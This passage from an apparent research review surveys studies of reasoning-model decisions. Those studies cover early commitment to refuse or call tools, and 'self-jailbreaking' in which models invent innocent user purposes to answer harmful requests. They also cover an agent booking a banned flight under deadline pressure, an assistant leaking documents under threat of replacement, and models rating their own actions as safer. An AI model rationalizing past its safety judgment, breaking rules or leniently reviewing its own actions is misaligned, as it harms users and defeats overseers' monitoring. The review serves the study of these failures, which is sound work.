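| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | – | 58% | – |

The strongest push therefore reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned. The paper's summary gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the 7% figure doesn't match these results.

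As a control, the researchers used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task. It disturbed the activations by a similar amount but reversed none of the decisions. This is good evidence that the tool-call direction affects the choice specifically and doesn't just disrupt the model.

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to push into the wrong choice, especially on When2Call, whereas a working check would have made it harder. However, the researchers applied the push at every token, so a model that reasoned received it hundreds more times and also reread everything it had written under its influence. The gap between 62% and 29% may come from this repeated pushing.

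The experiment also doesn't show that the model's state before reasoning determines its decision. The direction came from that early state, but the push continued until the end. A stricter test would apply the push only while the model reads the request, then let it reason undisturbed. If the choice still changed, the early state would have caused the change. If the model returned to its original choice, the reasoning would have counteracted the push.

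For both models and in both directions, the decisions that steering reversed had originally taken more reasoning, on average, than the others. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards using a tool on When2Call, the reversed decisions had originally averaged 420 tokens of reasoning and the others 158. This suggests that some decisions were less settled than others. Steering may have worked mainly on those that were already difficult for the model.

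### Reasoning that defends the new choice

In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was `set_volume`. Before the model began reasoning, the probe estimated a 16% chance of a tool call. Without steering, the model replied that it had no way to play music.

When the researchers pushed the model towards a tool call, it still wrote that the request was about music, not volume. It then justified the call by suggesting that the user might want the song played through `set_volume`, and concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

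To see how common this was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the reasoning with and without steering. Across both steered models and both test sets, the two judges gave matching classifications for 161 cases in which steering towards tool use had changed the decision. In 108 of them, the steered reasoning included an invented fact, setting or user intention. In another 48, it acknowledged a constraint but dismissed it with a weak argument.

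The reasoning differed when the model was steered away from a tool. The judges agreed on 88 of these changed decisions. The model invented support in only 4 of them, and in 61 it hesitated at length or switched between positions. For example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. The steered model's reasoning dwelt on whether the tool needed the state as well as the city and ran almost three times as long. The model then asked the user for more details.

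These counts show that models can rationalize, but they don't measure how often models do so without steering. The steering forced the models into choices they would not otherwise have made. A model that calls a tool when none is suitable almost has to invent a reason. The judges also knew which response had been steered, which could have influenced their classifications.

### Refusing or complying

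Ri and colleagues looked for pre-commitment in models' decisions about whether to refuse a request, which are more closely related to safety. They tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded suspicious.

A probe on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would finally refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier that saw only the first word did barely better than chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the text. Probes trained on the request as the model read it were weak until close to the end, which suggests that the model's lean towards refusing or complying forms once it has read nearly the whole request.

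The researchers then tested how firmly the early reasoning fixes the outcome. For each request, they sampled eight chains of thought and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. At each point they sampled eight final responses and calculated q, the share that refused. Their measure, called continuation variance, is the average of this quantity over the chains:

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

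If all eight responses agree, the value is 0. If four refuse and four comply, it is 1. If seven refuse and one complies, q is 7/8 and the value is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44. A model that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

The models averaged less than 0.2 after the first fifth of their reasoning, and the average kept falling as they reasoned further. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after this point and that later reasoning mostly completes what the opening began.

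Continuation variance supports only part of that conclusion, because it measures whether responses from the same point in the reasoning agree with one another, not whether they agree with responses from a later point. If all eight responses comply after 20% of the reasoning and all eight refuse after all of it, the variance is zero both times, even though the reasoning has reversed the decision.

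A low average can also hide undecided cases, where an agent would most need its reasoning. If 80 out of 100 chains are completely settled and the other 20 are evenly split, the average is still only 0.2.

Ri and colleagues also tested the effect of length more directly by comparing outcomes across different amounts of reasoning. Longer reasoning changed some outcomes, mostly by making a model more or less willing to comply in general, as turning reasoning on did. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

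### Deliberation that changes nothing

A chain of thought can appear to weigh both sides even when the outcome is already settled. To look for this, Ri and colleagues took the reasoning about 500 requests and had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. They then looked for places where the reasoning switched sides. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one switch, depending on the model.

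For each switch, the researchers cut the reasoning off just before and just after it, and sampled 100 final responses at each point. They called the outcome "locked" if at least 95% of the responses before the switch were the same. About 74% of the switches happened when the outcome was locked. For instance, a model might write that a request could be dangerous after all, even though 97 of the 100 responses sampled just before that point complied with it.

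Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation therefore occurs in these models, but it is uncommon.

"Locked" means locked by that point in the reasoning, not before the reasoning started. A model could use its first few sentences to reach a sound decision and then go over the arguments again. The later switches would have no effect, but the early reasoning would have mattered.

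The same study tested whether reminders make models deliberate more. One method starts the reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Switches per chain fell by 61%, so the reminder seems to have changed the model's starting position without making it weigh the request more carefully. None of the nine methods tested, including several that retrain the model, reduced both kinds of mistake in any of the four models.

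### What an early lean does and doesn't prove

An agent's early lean can be correct. If someone asks an agent to erase a company's only backup, the agent should lean towards refusing before it writes anything. Ri and colleagues make the same point about unambiguous requests, where more reasoning adds little.

Reasoning can still be useful when a probe can predict the decision before the reasoning starts. The reasoning may reliably lead to the same conclusion, as with the stable verdicts in Na's study, and the probe may only detect the features of the request that lead the reasoning to that conclusion.

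The predictions are also imperfect. Ri and colleagues' probes averaged between 76% and 88% accuracy when used to make yes-or-no predictions of refusals and compliances. Turning reasoning on reversed up to 30% of the models' usual choices, which is too many to say that reasoning has no effect on the decision.

All of these models are fairly small, and all are open because researchers need access to a model's activations to use a probe. Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the Qwen model in their main tests. In both models, refusals and compliances were easiest to tell apart at the start and end of the reasoning. This suggests that the effect doesn't disappear with a moderate increase in size, but the leading commercial models are much more capable and could behave differently.

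### Pre-commitment depends on the question

The strongest reason to doubt that models always decide first comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes on five ordinary chat models that had been told to think step by step before answering yes-or-no questions. The probes predicted the final answer very well on most tasks but did much worse on logical deduction, such as working out the order of books on a shelf. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

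| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The model's answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning did not improve accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the model seems to have worked out more of its answer while writing. An agent may do the same when it has to trace a script through several steps to learn what the script deletes.

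A model can also give up an early answer when its chain of thought supports a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models usually kept their original answer. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms. The models could answer these questions without any reasoning, and the probes had predicted their answers almost perfectly.

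Cox and colleagues also steered the models towards wrong answers and found that their reasoning failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. At other times it reasoned correctly but ignored the result. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

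The second kind of failure resembles that of the agents in *SEAM*, which wrote down a danger and went ahead anyway. But the cause may be simpler here, because the researchers were still steering the model while it wrote its final answer and may have changed that answer directly, without affecting the judgment behind it.

The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in the study with special training in reasoning. Probes predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of their computation in the chain of thought. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, in which probes predicted the same model's tool calls and refusals before it had reasoned.

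The kind of decision could explain the difference. A model may be able to tell from the request alone whether to refuse or use a tool, but not whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts. The failed steering is weaker evidence because the method may have caused the failure. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their own steering tests because its architecture requires a different technique.

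### When the first answer is wrong

Pre-commitment is most dangerous when the obvious answer is wrong. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied this with a single question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, with different instructions and with reasoning on or off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. The other 6 responses were unclear. Nine of those ten correct answers came with reasoning on, but Jo estimates that reasoning corrected the answer in only about 5% of attempts. In one chain of reasoning, the model began to consider where the car was, then dropped the point and compared walking speed, weather and effort.

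In an earlier version of this experiment, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the error rate with reasoning on appeared to be as low as 45% under some instructions. Jo then read the responses without a clear answer and found that most had run out of tokens mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the error rate was between 85% and 100%. A low token limit can therefore make a model look more accurate if researchers count its unfinished responses as avoided mistakes.

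Jo also tried to detect the answer before the model gave it, using an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the model committed to an answer, the oracle predicted "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with "walk" and in 5 of 6 runs that ended with "drive". Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in the process.

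The evidence for this is weak because the oracle was unreliable. Even when given the activations for the answer itself, it identified "drive" in only 3 of the 6 correct runs. In the same test, it identified "walk" in 2 to 11 of 16 runs, depending on how Jo worded the question. The oracle may have been picking up the subject of the reasoning instead of the decision. The high error rate with reasoning on is better evidence that a wrong first answer can persist through long deliberation, although it comes from one model and one question.

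### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models can also deliberate without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, so it will probably keep improving.

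The more a model can work out without writing, the less its chain of thought can show about how it reached a decision. If researchers can use a probe to read the decision before the model writes its first word, it could be a hasty guess or the result of careful reasoning that the model never wrote down.

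## How reasoning lowers the perceived harm of a plan

Even when a probe can predict a decision in advance, the reasoning that follows may still be fair. The reasoning becomes a safety problem when it makes a dangerous action look safer than the evidence supports.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old reports, and its user has said that the clean-up is urgent. The agent may have decided to delete the folder before it writes anything. Its chain of thought may also be unfaithful, if it mentions only the age of the files when the urgency was the deciding factor. Or its reasoning may be motivated, meaning that a favoured conclusion affects how it weighs the evidence. For example, it might dwell on the age of the files and pass quickly over a recent edit.

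A chain of thought can show motivated reasoning and still accurately record how the agent decided. If the agent gave the recent edit almost no weight, a chain of thought that dismisses it in half a sentence is accurate. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, therefore treat bias and faithfulness (whether the text matches the model's real reasons) as separate questions. Someone who checks only for faithfulness would miss the bias.

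### Inventing an innocent explanation

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open reasoning models trained on subjects such as maths, science and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%. The researchers fixed the thinking budget at 500 tokens, so these figures don't show the effect of longer reasoning. They also don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of reasoning before answering. Both may matter, because the paper cites earlier research in which reasoning models became much safer when they were stopped from thinking.

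The models still seemed to recognise the harm. When the researchers added a question asking whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But every request in the set was harmful, so the result doesn't show how well the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

When the models reasoned freely about the same requests, they often found a reason to help. They assumed the user was a security professional, a student or a novelist, although the user had not said so. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safety training, and here the model supplies the trick itself. One of the models, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the justifications it usually gave in that training data.

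GPT-5 identified the sentences that contained such excuses, and its labels agreed closely with human ones. Depending on the model, excuses appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases that ended in a harmful answer, which means that many harmful answers had another cause. A general increase in compliance may be one such cause. The internal state of s1.1-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version, already leaned strongly towards helping when the model finished reading a request.

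Yong and Bach also report that the models had noted the harm in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases. This figure partly follows from their definition, because they told GPT-5 to count an excuse only if the model clearly understood that the request was harmful.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently reports a similar pattern. In DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of the harmful answers came after the model had recognised the risk. Across five models, the most common way of overriding that judgment was to decide that adding a warning was enough, which accounted for more than 55% of cases. GPT-oss-20b sometimes did the same in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Inventing an innocent purpose accounted for 37% to 41% of cases across the five models.

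Users may have supplied some of the innocent purposes, because the requests came from a collection that includes thousands of tactics for tricking models.

### Measuring perceived harm

To see whether an excuse changes a model's internal judgment, Yong and Bach looked for a direction in its activations that represents perceived harm:

1. They took 100 questions from a test of whether models refuse too much. One asks how to "kill" a computer process.
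2. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was made, to label each question as safe or unsafe. One set of instructions told it to see every request as harmful, and an opposite set told it to see every request as harmless.
3. They kept only the responses that followed the instructions.
4. At each layer, they subtracted the average "harmless" activations from the average "harmful" ones, as in the steering experiments on tool calls.

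The result is a direction vₗ for each layer l. The researchers then measured how far s1.1-7B's activations hₗ at the end of a sentence point in that direction:

score = (hₗ · vₗ) / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the combined length of the directions from all the layers, which puts the scores on a common scale. A higher score means the model's state looks more like that of a model calling a request unsafe. The score isn't a probability of harm, so it can't be calibrated the way a risk rating can.

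The researchers built a second direction, for compliance, using instructions to help with everything or refuse everything. It overlapped little with the direction for perceived harm. When the model had to classify a harmful request, pushing against the perceived-harm direction made it answer that the request was safe, while pushing against the compliance direction made it decline the task. This suggests that the perceived-harm direction represents a judgment about the request and not just a tendency to refuse. It could still partly represent a tendency to write the word "unsafe", because the instructions used to create it also specified the label.

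Yong and Bach publish one sentence-by-sentence trace, in which s1.1-7B responds to a request for help with extremist material. Early on, the model writes that this is illegal in many places, then suggests making a mock version for educational purposes. Later it writes that the user may be curious, writing a story, or doing research as a student, with reminders to be careful in between. The perceived-harm score tends to fall and the compliance score tends to rise at the sentences containing these excuses. By the end, the model is planning how to help.

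This is one example from one model, and the paper describes it inconsistently. It says the scores decrease by "becoming less negative", which would be an increase. The level of the scores also depends on whether the researchers built the direction from activations over the responses or over the prompts. Harmful requests had negative scores with the response activations, as if the model represented them as safe, but strongly positive scores with the prompt activations. The scores dropped at the excuses with both methods, so the changes are more informative than the levels.

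Researchers could repeat the measurement on a much larger scale with *HarmThoughts* (2026), which contains 56,931 labelled sentences from 1,018 chains of thought. But it includes only chains rated as harmful or partly harmful, so it can't show how often a model makes an excuse and then refuses.

### Removing the excuse and restoring the harm

Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses on 102 cases that they had labelled by hand. When the model wrote an excuse, they went back and had it rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained one. They then compared how each version changed the scores:

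| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The earlier reasoning was identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the sentence. All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harm. Assuming an innocent purpose lowered it most (by 4.1), and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it least (by 1.9).

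The test doesn't compare invented excuses with true ones. If a request really came from a researcher, a lower score might be reasonable. The experiment shows that the model's internal judgment responds to the excuse, but that judgment is wrong only because nothing supports the excuse.

The researchers next pushed the model's activations back towards perceived harm just after an excuse. Without the push, the model gave a usable outline of the harmful task about 90% of the time. Stronger pushes produced more refusals, which suggests that the fall in perceived harm helps cause the compliance. The researchers tested this only on harmful requests, so a strong push might make the model refuse harmless ones too.

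Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 training examples plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety rules. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did no worse on maths and science questions. When they tried several methods of tricking it, the model still gave harmful answers about 14% to 20% of the time.

After the training, about 37% of the chains of thought that ended in a safe response still contained an excuse. The model's compliance score had fallen, so the training seems to have made it less willing to act on its excuses. The training may also have made the model more reluctant in general, which the evaluation could not rule out because it did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Either way, an excuse in a chain of thought is an imperfect sign of what the model will do.

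### Confirming the first answer

Reasoning can also lower perceived harm when the model invents nothing but looks only for support for its first answer. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, call this confirmatory reasoning. They class it as a shortcut, along with relying on familiar rules of thumb and following only part of an instruction.

Turning reasoning on made four Qwen3 models give harmful answers more often. The share of harmful answers rose from 7–15% to 14–23% across the models, with the largest increase in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 7.6% to 23.1%. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes medium-sized Qwen3 models safer.

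To test the effect of the shortcuts directly, Yan and colleagues trained eight models on solutions to school maths problems. Another model had rewritten the solutions into two versions of similar length, one with the shortcuts added and one with them removed. Training with the shortcuts raised the share of harmful answers by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points without them. The increase was larger with the shortcuts in seven of the eight models.

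The maths problems didn't involve danger, so the result suggests that a habit of careless reasoning can carry over to safety decisions. It also suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length, as Yoon and colleagues found for confidence in answers. But the training data mixed all three shortcuts, so we can't tell from the experiment how much confirmatory reasoning contributed.

Yan and colleagues also used probes on Qwen3-4B and found that harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separate in its activations, with or without reasoning. This is compatible with the falling scores that Yong and Bach found, because a model could lower its harm score for a dangerous request and still rank it above every harmless one. The model would distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but an agent that stops only above a fixed level of risk could then let the dangerous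 action through.

### Arguing in both directions

Most of these excuses make danger look smaller, but Howe and Carroll show that motivated reasoning can also favour caution. Their questions offered a choice between a guaranteed, middling outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The gamble had the higher average payoff in some questions and the lower in others, so neither option was always right.

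The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B with a reward for recommending the safe option, and another with a reward for recommending the risky one. They then gave each copy written principles that favored the opposite choice. As training went on, both copies disobeyed the principles more often and wrote more arguments that twisted the principles to fit the choice they had learned.

The same thing happened in a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In one example, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward. It argued that it might not need the larger one in a year.

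An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might reason in this way towards a lower estimate of risk, while one trained mainly to avoid trouble might reach a higher one. Howe and Carroll measured choices and the quality of the reasoning, so their results don't show whether a stated probability of harm would also change.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale and gave the same score as the model in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. When the researchers grouped scores of 1 and 2 against scores of 3 to 5, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.802.

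All 50 examples came from the task about rewards now or later, so the check doesn't directly cover choices between risky and safe options. Both raters could also have called the reasoning motivated just because they saw the model argue against its principles.

The instructions in the main experiment may have encouraged rationalization by having the model give its preferred answer before it went through the principles. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, but obedience still declined during training in most settings. The researchers ran each experiment only once. Rationalizations can also mislead automated readers, because a small model sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning, even though it had correctly rejected the same answer without it.

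### Answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning by comparing what a model does with and without an outside influence. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, once on their own and once with a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours option B. They classified the answers in three ways:

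| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same answer as before |

The models rarely switched to an option that the hint did not favour, so random changes can't explain most of the motivated answers. The researchers then trained probes only on cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes separated motivated answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. This is better than chance, but other probes scored above 0.9 for tool calls, so the models' state before reasoning only partly determines whether a hint will succeed.

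Motivated and aligned answers are hard to tell apart from the outside because the model ends up choosing the hinted option in both cases. A probe used before the reasoning distinguished them about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought, and a probe used at the end of the reasoning did better.

An unsure model can sensibly follow a hint that an expert favours B, but its explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out the expert. The labels therefore identify unfaithful explanations more directly than they identify biased weighing of evidence. The study also covers only multiple-choice answers, not risk ratings.

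### Telling rationalization from a fair change of mind

An agent may have a good reason to lower its risk rating. If it finds a log showing that a backup finished an hour ago, it should think permanent data loss less likely. The change is justified if it rests on the input or on sound general knowledge, and if the agent would have made it whatever result it favoured. Researchers can test this by removing the agent's stake in the result, switching which option it favours, or checking the facts in its reasoning.

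#### Removing the stake

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule that banned air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and wrote that it would book a flight "as an exception". When nothing in the task suggested urgency, the agent faced the same obstacle and refused.

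Across Jiang and Tang's tests, pressure reduced GPT-4o's rule-following from 71% to 55% of the rules, while its success at the tasks rose from 61% to 69%. Asking it to criticise its own plan first did not help, as it then followed 53% of the rules under pressure. They also used GPT-4o to score how much the agents rationalized, so the model was partly scoring its own reasoning.

Researchers need to record an agent's risk rating as well as its action, because a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove rationalization. A benefit can justify a risk without making it smaller. An agent that puts the risk of harm at 5% could reasonably accept it to meet an important deadline and refuse otherwise. But the deadline has no bearing on how likely the harm is, so it shouldn't by itself move the agent's estimate from 5% to 1%.

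Changing one factor at a time can also show whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether to check safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing.

If every problem led to a failed launch, checking would save an average of 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. The models nearly always explained their choices with expected values like these, but raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased their rate of checking by at most 21 percentage points.

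Tafveez then selected cases in which the models skipped the check. Removing the cost of checking reversed 91% to 100% of these decisions. Raising the probability to 70% reversed only 9% to 30% for three of the models, and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models therefore gave probability more weight in their explanations than in their decisions.

Labels based on the text alone are less reliable. Another model labeled 98% to 99% of the explanations for launching after a check as rationalization. But the models mostly launched when the check had found a negligible problem, and in those cases launching was the expected choice.

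#### Reversing the favoured option

Researchers could ask an agent to rate the same command twice, once when its goal favours running the command and once when its goal favours leaving things alone. The evidence is the same both times, so the probability of harm should be too:

bias = P(harm, goal favours leaving) − P(harm, goal favours running)

If the ratings are 12% and 3%, the bias is 9 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this without knowing whether the command is harmful, but the result doesn't show which rating is more accurate.

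The goal must not provide evidence of its own. A user's wish to keep a folder, for instance, suggests that it may contain something valuable. Awarding points for one choice or the other would be cleaner. Even then, the test could miss a preference that comes from training. A model like those of Howe and Carroll might favour the risky option whatever the prompt rewards, so researchers would also need to compare it with a copy from before the training.

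#### Checking the facts

A reader can check each factual claim that supports an action against the instructions and tool results. This check would have caught the imaginary students and novelists, as well as the invented facts that models used to defend tool calls when researchers steered them. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) report that customer-service agents stated a false fact that seemed to permit the action before 26% of 227 rule-breaking changes and before none of 667 allowed ones.

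An agent can rely on general knowledge that isn't in the input, such as the fact that browsers rebuild their caches. But a claim about this particular folder or user needs a source.

A model can reasonably consider that a user might be a student, as long as it doesn't treat this as fact. Some people who send suspicious requests have innocent reasons, and if the model's first estimate of the risk already allowed for them, thinking of one example shouldn't change it. Imagining only innocent users will make a model underestimate the risk, and imagining only criminals will have the opposite effect.

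Researchers can test whether an unsupported claim affected the judgment by removing it and letting the agent reason again from that point, much as Yong and Bach did with their rewritten sentences. If the risk rating rises, for example from 2% to 15%, the low rating depended on something the agent had made up. The action must look the same in both runs, because models can also give lower risk ratings to actions that appear to be their own.

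## How agents rate actions they have already produced

A developer can have an agent check its work by asking it another question in the same conversation, such as how risky its last action was. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the task and the action. But the action appears in the conversation as the model's own, which can change the rating.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own than when they see the same action in a fresh conversation. In their one test of thinking budgets, more reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias. Agents also greatly overestimate how often their work will succeed, but this is a separate problem because it concerns success rather than harm and occurs even when a fresh copy of the model reviews the work.

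### One action in three places

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar and colleagues had models rate actions in three formats:

1. In a fresh conversation, the user's message contains the action, and nothing suggests that the model produced it.
2. In the same turn, the model produces the action and the rating in a single response.
3. In a later turn, the action is in one of the model's earlier responses, and the user then asks for a rating.

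Self-attribution bias is the difference between the rating in the first format and the rating in either of the others. It differs from self-preference, in which a model choosing between several texts favours the one it wrote. A model might prefer its own text because that text is better, but a difference in quality can't explain why it gives the same action two different ratings.

In some tests, models rated their own actions. In others, the researchers placed an action from another model or a person in the model's turn, so that it looked like the model's own.

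The four main tests differ in how much the researchers knew about the actions:

| Test | What the models rated | What the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Fixes for software bugs | Whether each fix passed the project's tests |
| Code risk | Fixes written after someone had planted unsafe instructions in the code | Every fix had followed the instructions and contained a security flaw |
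| Computer use | 200 scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | Their own estimate of the risk |
| Confidential email | Messages sent by an assistant under threat of replacement, some of which leaked documents | No measured outcome |

The models gave ratings on a scale of about 0 to 10. Simpler tests used exam questions and ethical dilemmas. The paper reports results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but lists eleven. All of them are at least a year old, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

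### Lower risk ratings and worse separation

The code-correctness test gives the clearest evidence because the project's tests show which fixes worked. When the model rated fixes in a fresh conversation, it scored the working fix above the failed one in about 99% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). This fell to 89% when it rated its own fix in the same turn and to 92% when it did so in a later turn.

AUROC fell because ratings rose more for the failed fixes than for the working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. The difference may come from the limits of the rating scale rather than from models' bias toward their own failed fixes, since a fix that already scores 9 has little room to rise.

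The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. In the text, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the corresponding graph's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. Either way, the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 appears to concern a single model. But if the caption is right, the ratings of a model's own code and of another model's code came from different reviewers, and they may differ simply because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reviewing.

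In the code-risk test, models rated code fixes as less risky when the fixes appeared as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve them. Every fix in the test contained a security flaw, so the lower ratings were clearly mistakes, but the test can't show whether the models also became worse at telling secure code from insecure code.

The most extreme changes came from the confidential-email test. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated a real leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. If the model rated such a leak as its own action, a safeguard that blocks any action rated above 5 would allow it, even though the rating from a fresh conversation would have blocked it.

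*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports average risk ratings for 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a link in a phishing email. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average fell from 82 before the action to 61 when the researchers asked about it in a later turn. The summary says the action was rated "20% less risky", but the rating fell by about 20 points, or about a quarter.

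In the computer-use scenarios, Khullar and colleagues excluded responses from these averages when the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or chose a safer one instead. The models might have rated these cases the riskiest, so including them could have made the average fall smaller.

The evidence is also mixed on which format is worse. Rating in the same turn lowered AUROC more in the code-correctness test. In the 65 computer-use scenarios, the fall was larger in a later turn (20.4 points) than in the same turn (15.6 points), although the earlier paper's text describes the same-turn effect as the strongest.

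The bias can also affect confidence in an answer. In the earlier paper, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, chose one, then rated the options again. Choosing an option gave them no new evidence for it, but they raised its correctness rating in 65% of cases and lowered it in 30%. On a set of made-up questions with no correct option, they became highly confident in whichever answer they had given.

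### Position matters more than a label

Telling a model that it wrote a piece of code has little effect on how it rates the code. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure code in a fresh conversation and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other. Ratings dropped much further when the code appeared in the model's own turn.

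The researchers tested these labels only in fresh conversations. The result therefore doesn't show whether a developer could remove the bias by telling a model, in the original conversation, to treat the action as someone else's.

In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself and the code appeared in the model's own turn. When the researchers placed another model's code in that turn, the bias often disappeared. Models may recognise something in their own text, such as how predictable it is to them, although the study did not identify the cause. In a fresh conversation, however, models were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code, according to the accompanying LessWrong post, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*.

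This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A developer might test a safety reviewer on stored examples of other models' actions, see an AUROC of 0.99 and choose a threshold accordingly. The reviewer could then do much worse when rating actions it has just taken. Stored examples can sometimes reveal the problem, since ratings also fell in the computer-use scenarios, where the models had not written the actions.

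*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with single mistakes. The researchers put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, a result from a tool or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these versions made the model significantly more likely to point out the mistake, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

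Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, which could explain part of the increase but can't explain all of it. When mistakes in maths problems appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never pointed them out. It pointed them out in 3% of cases when the repeated claim came from a tool and in 87% when the claim came from memory.

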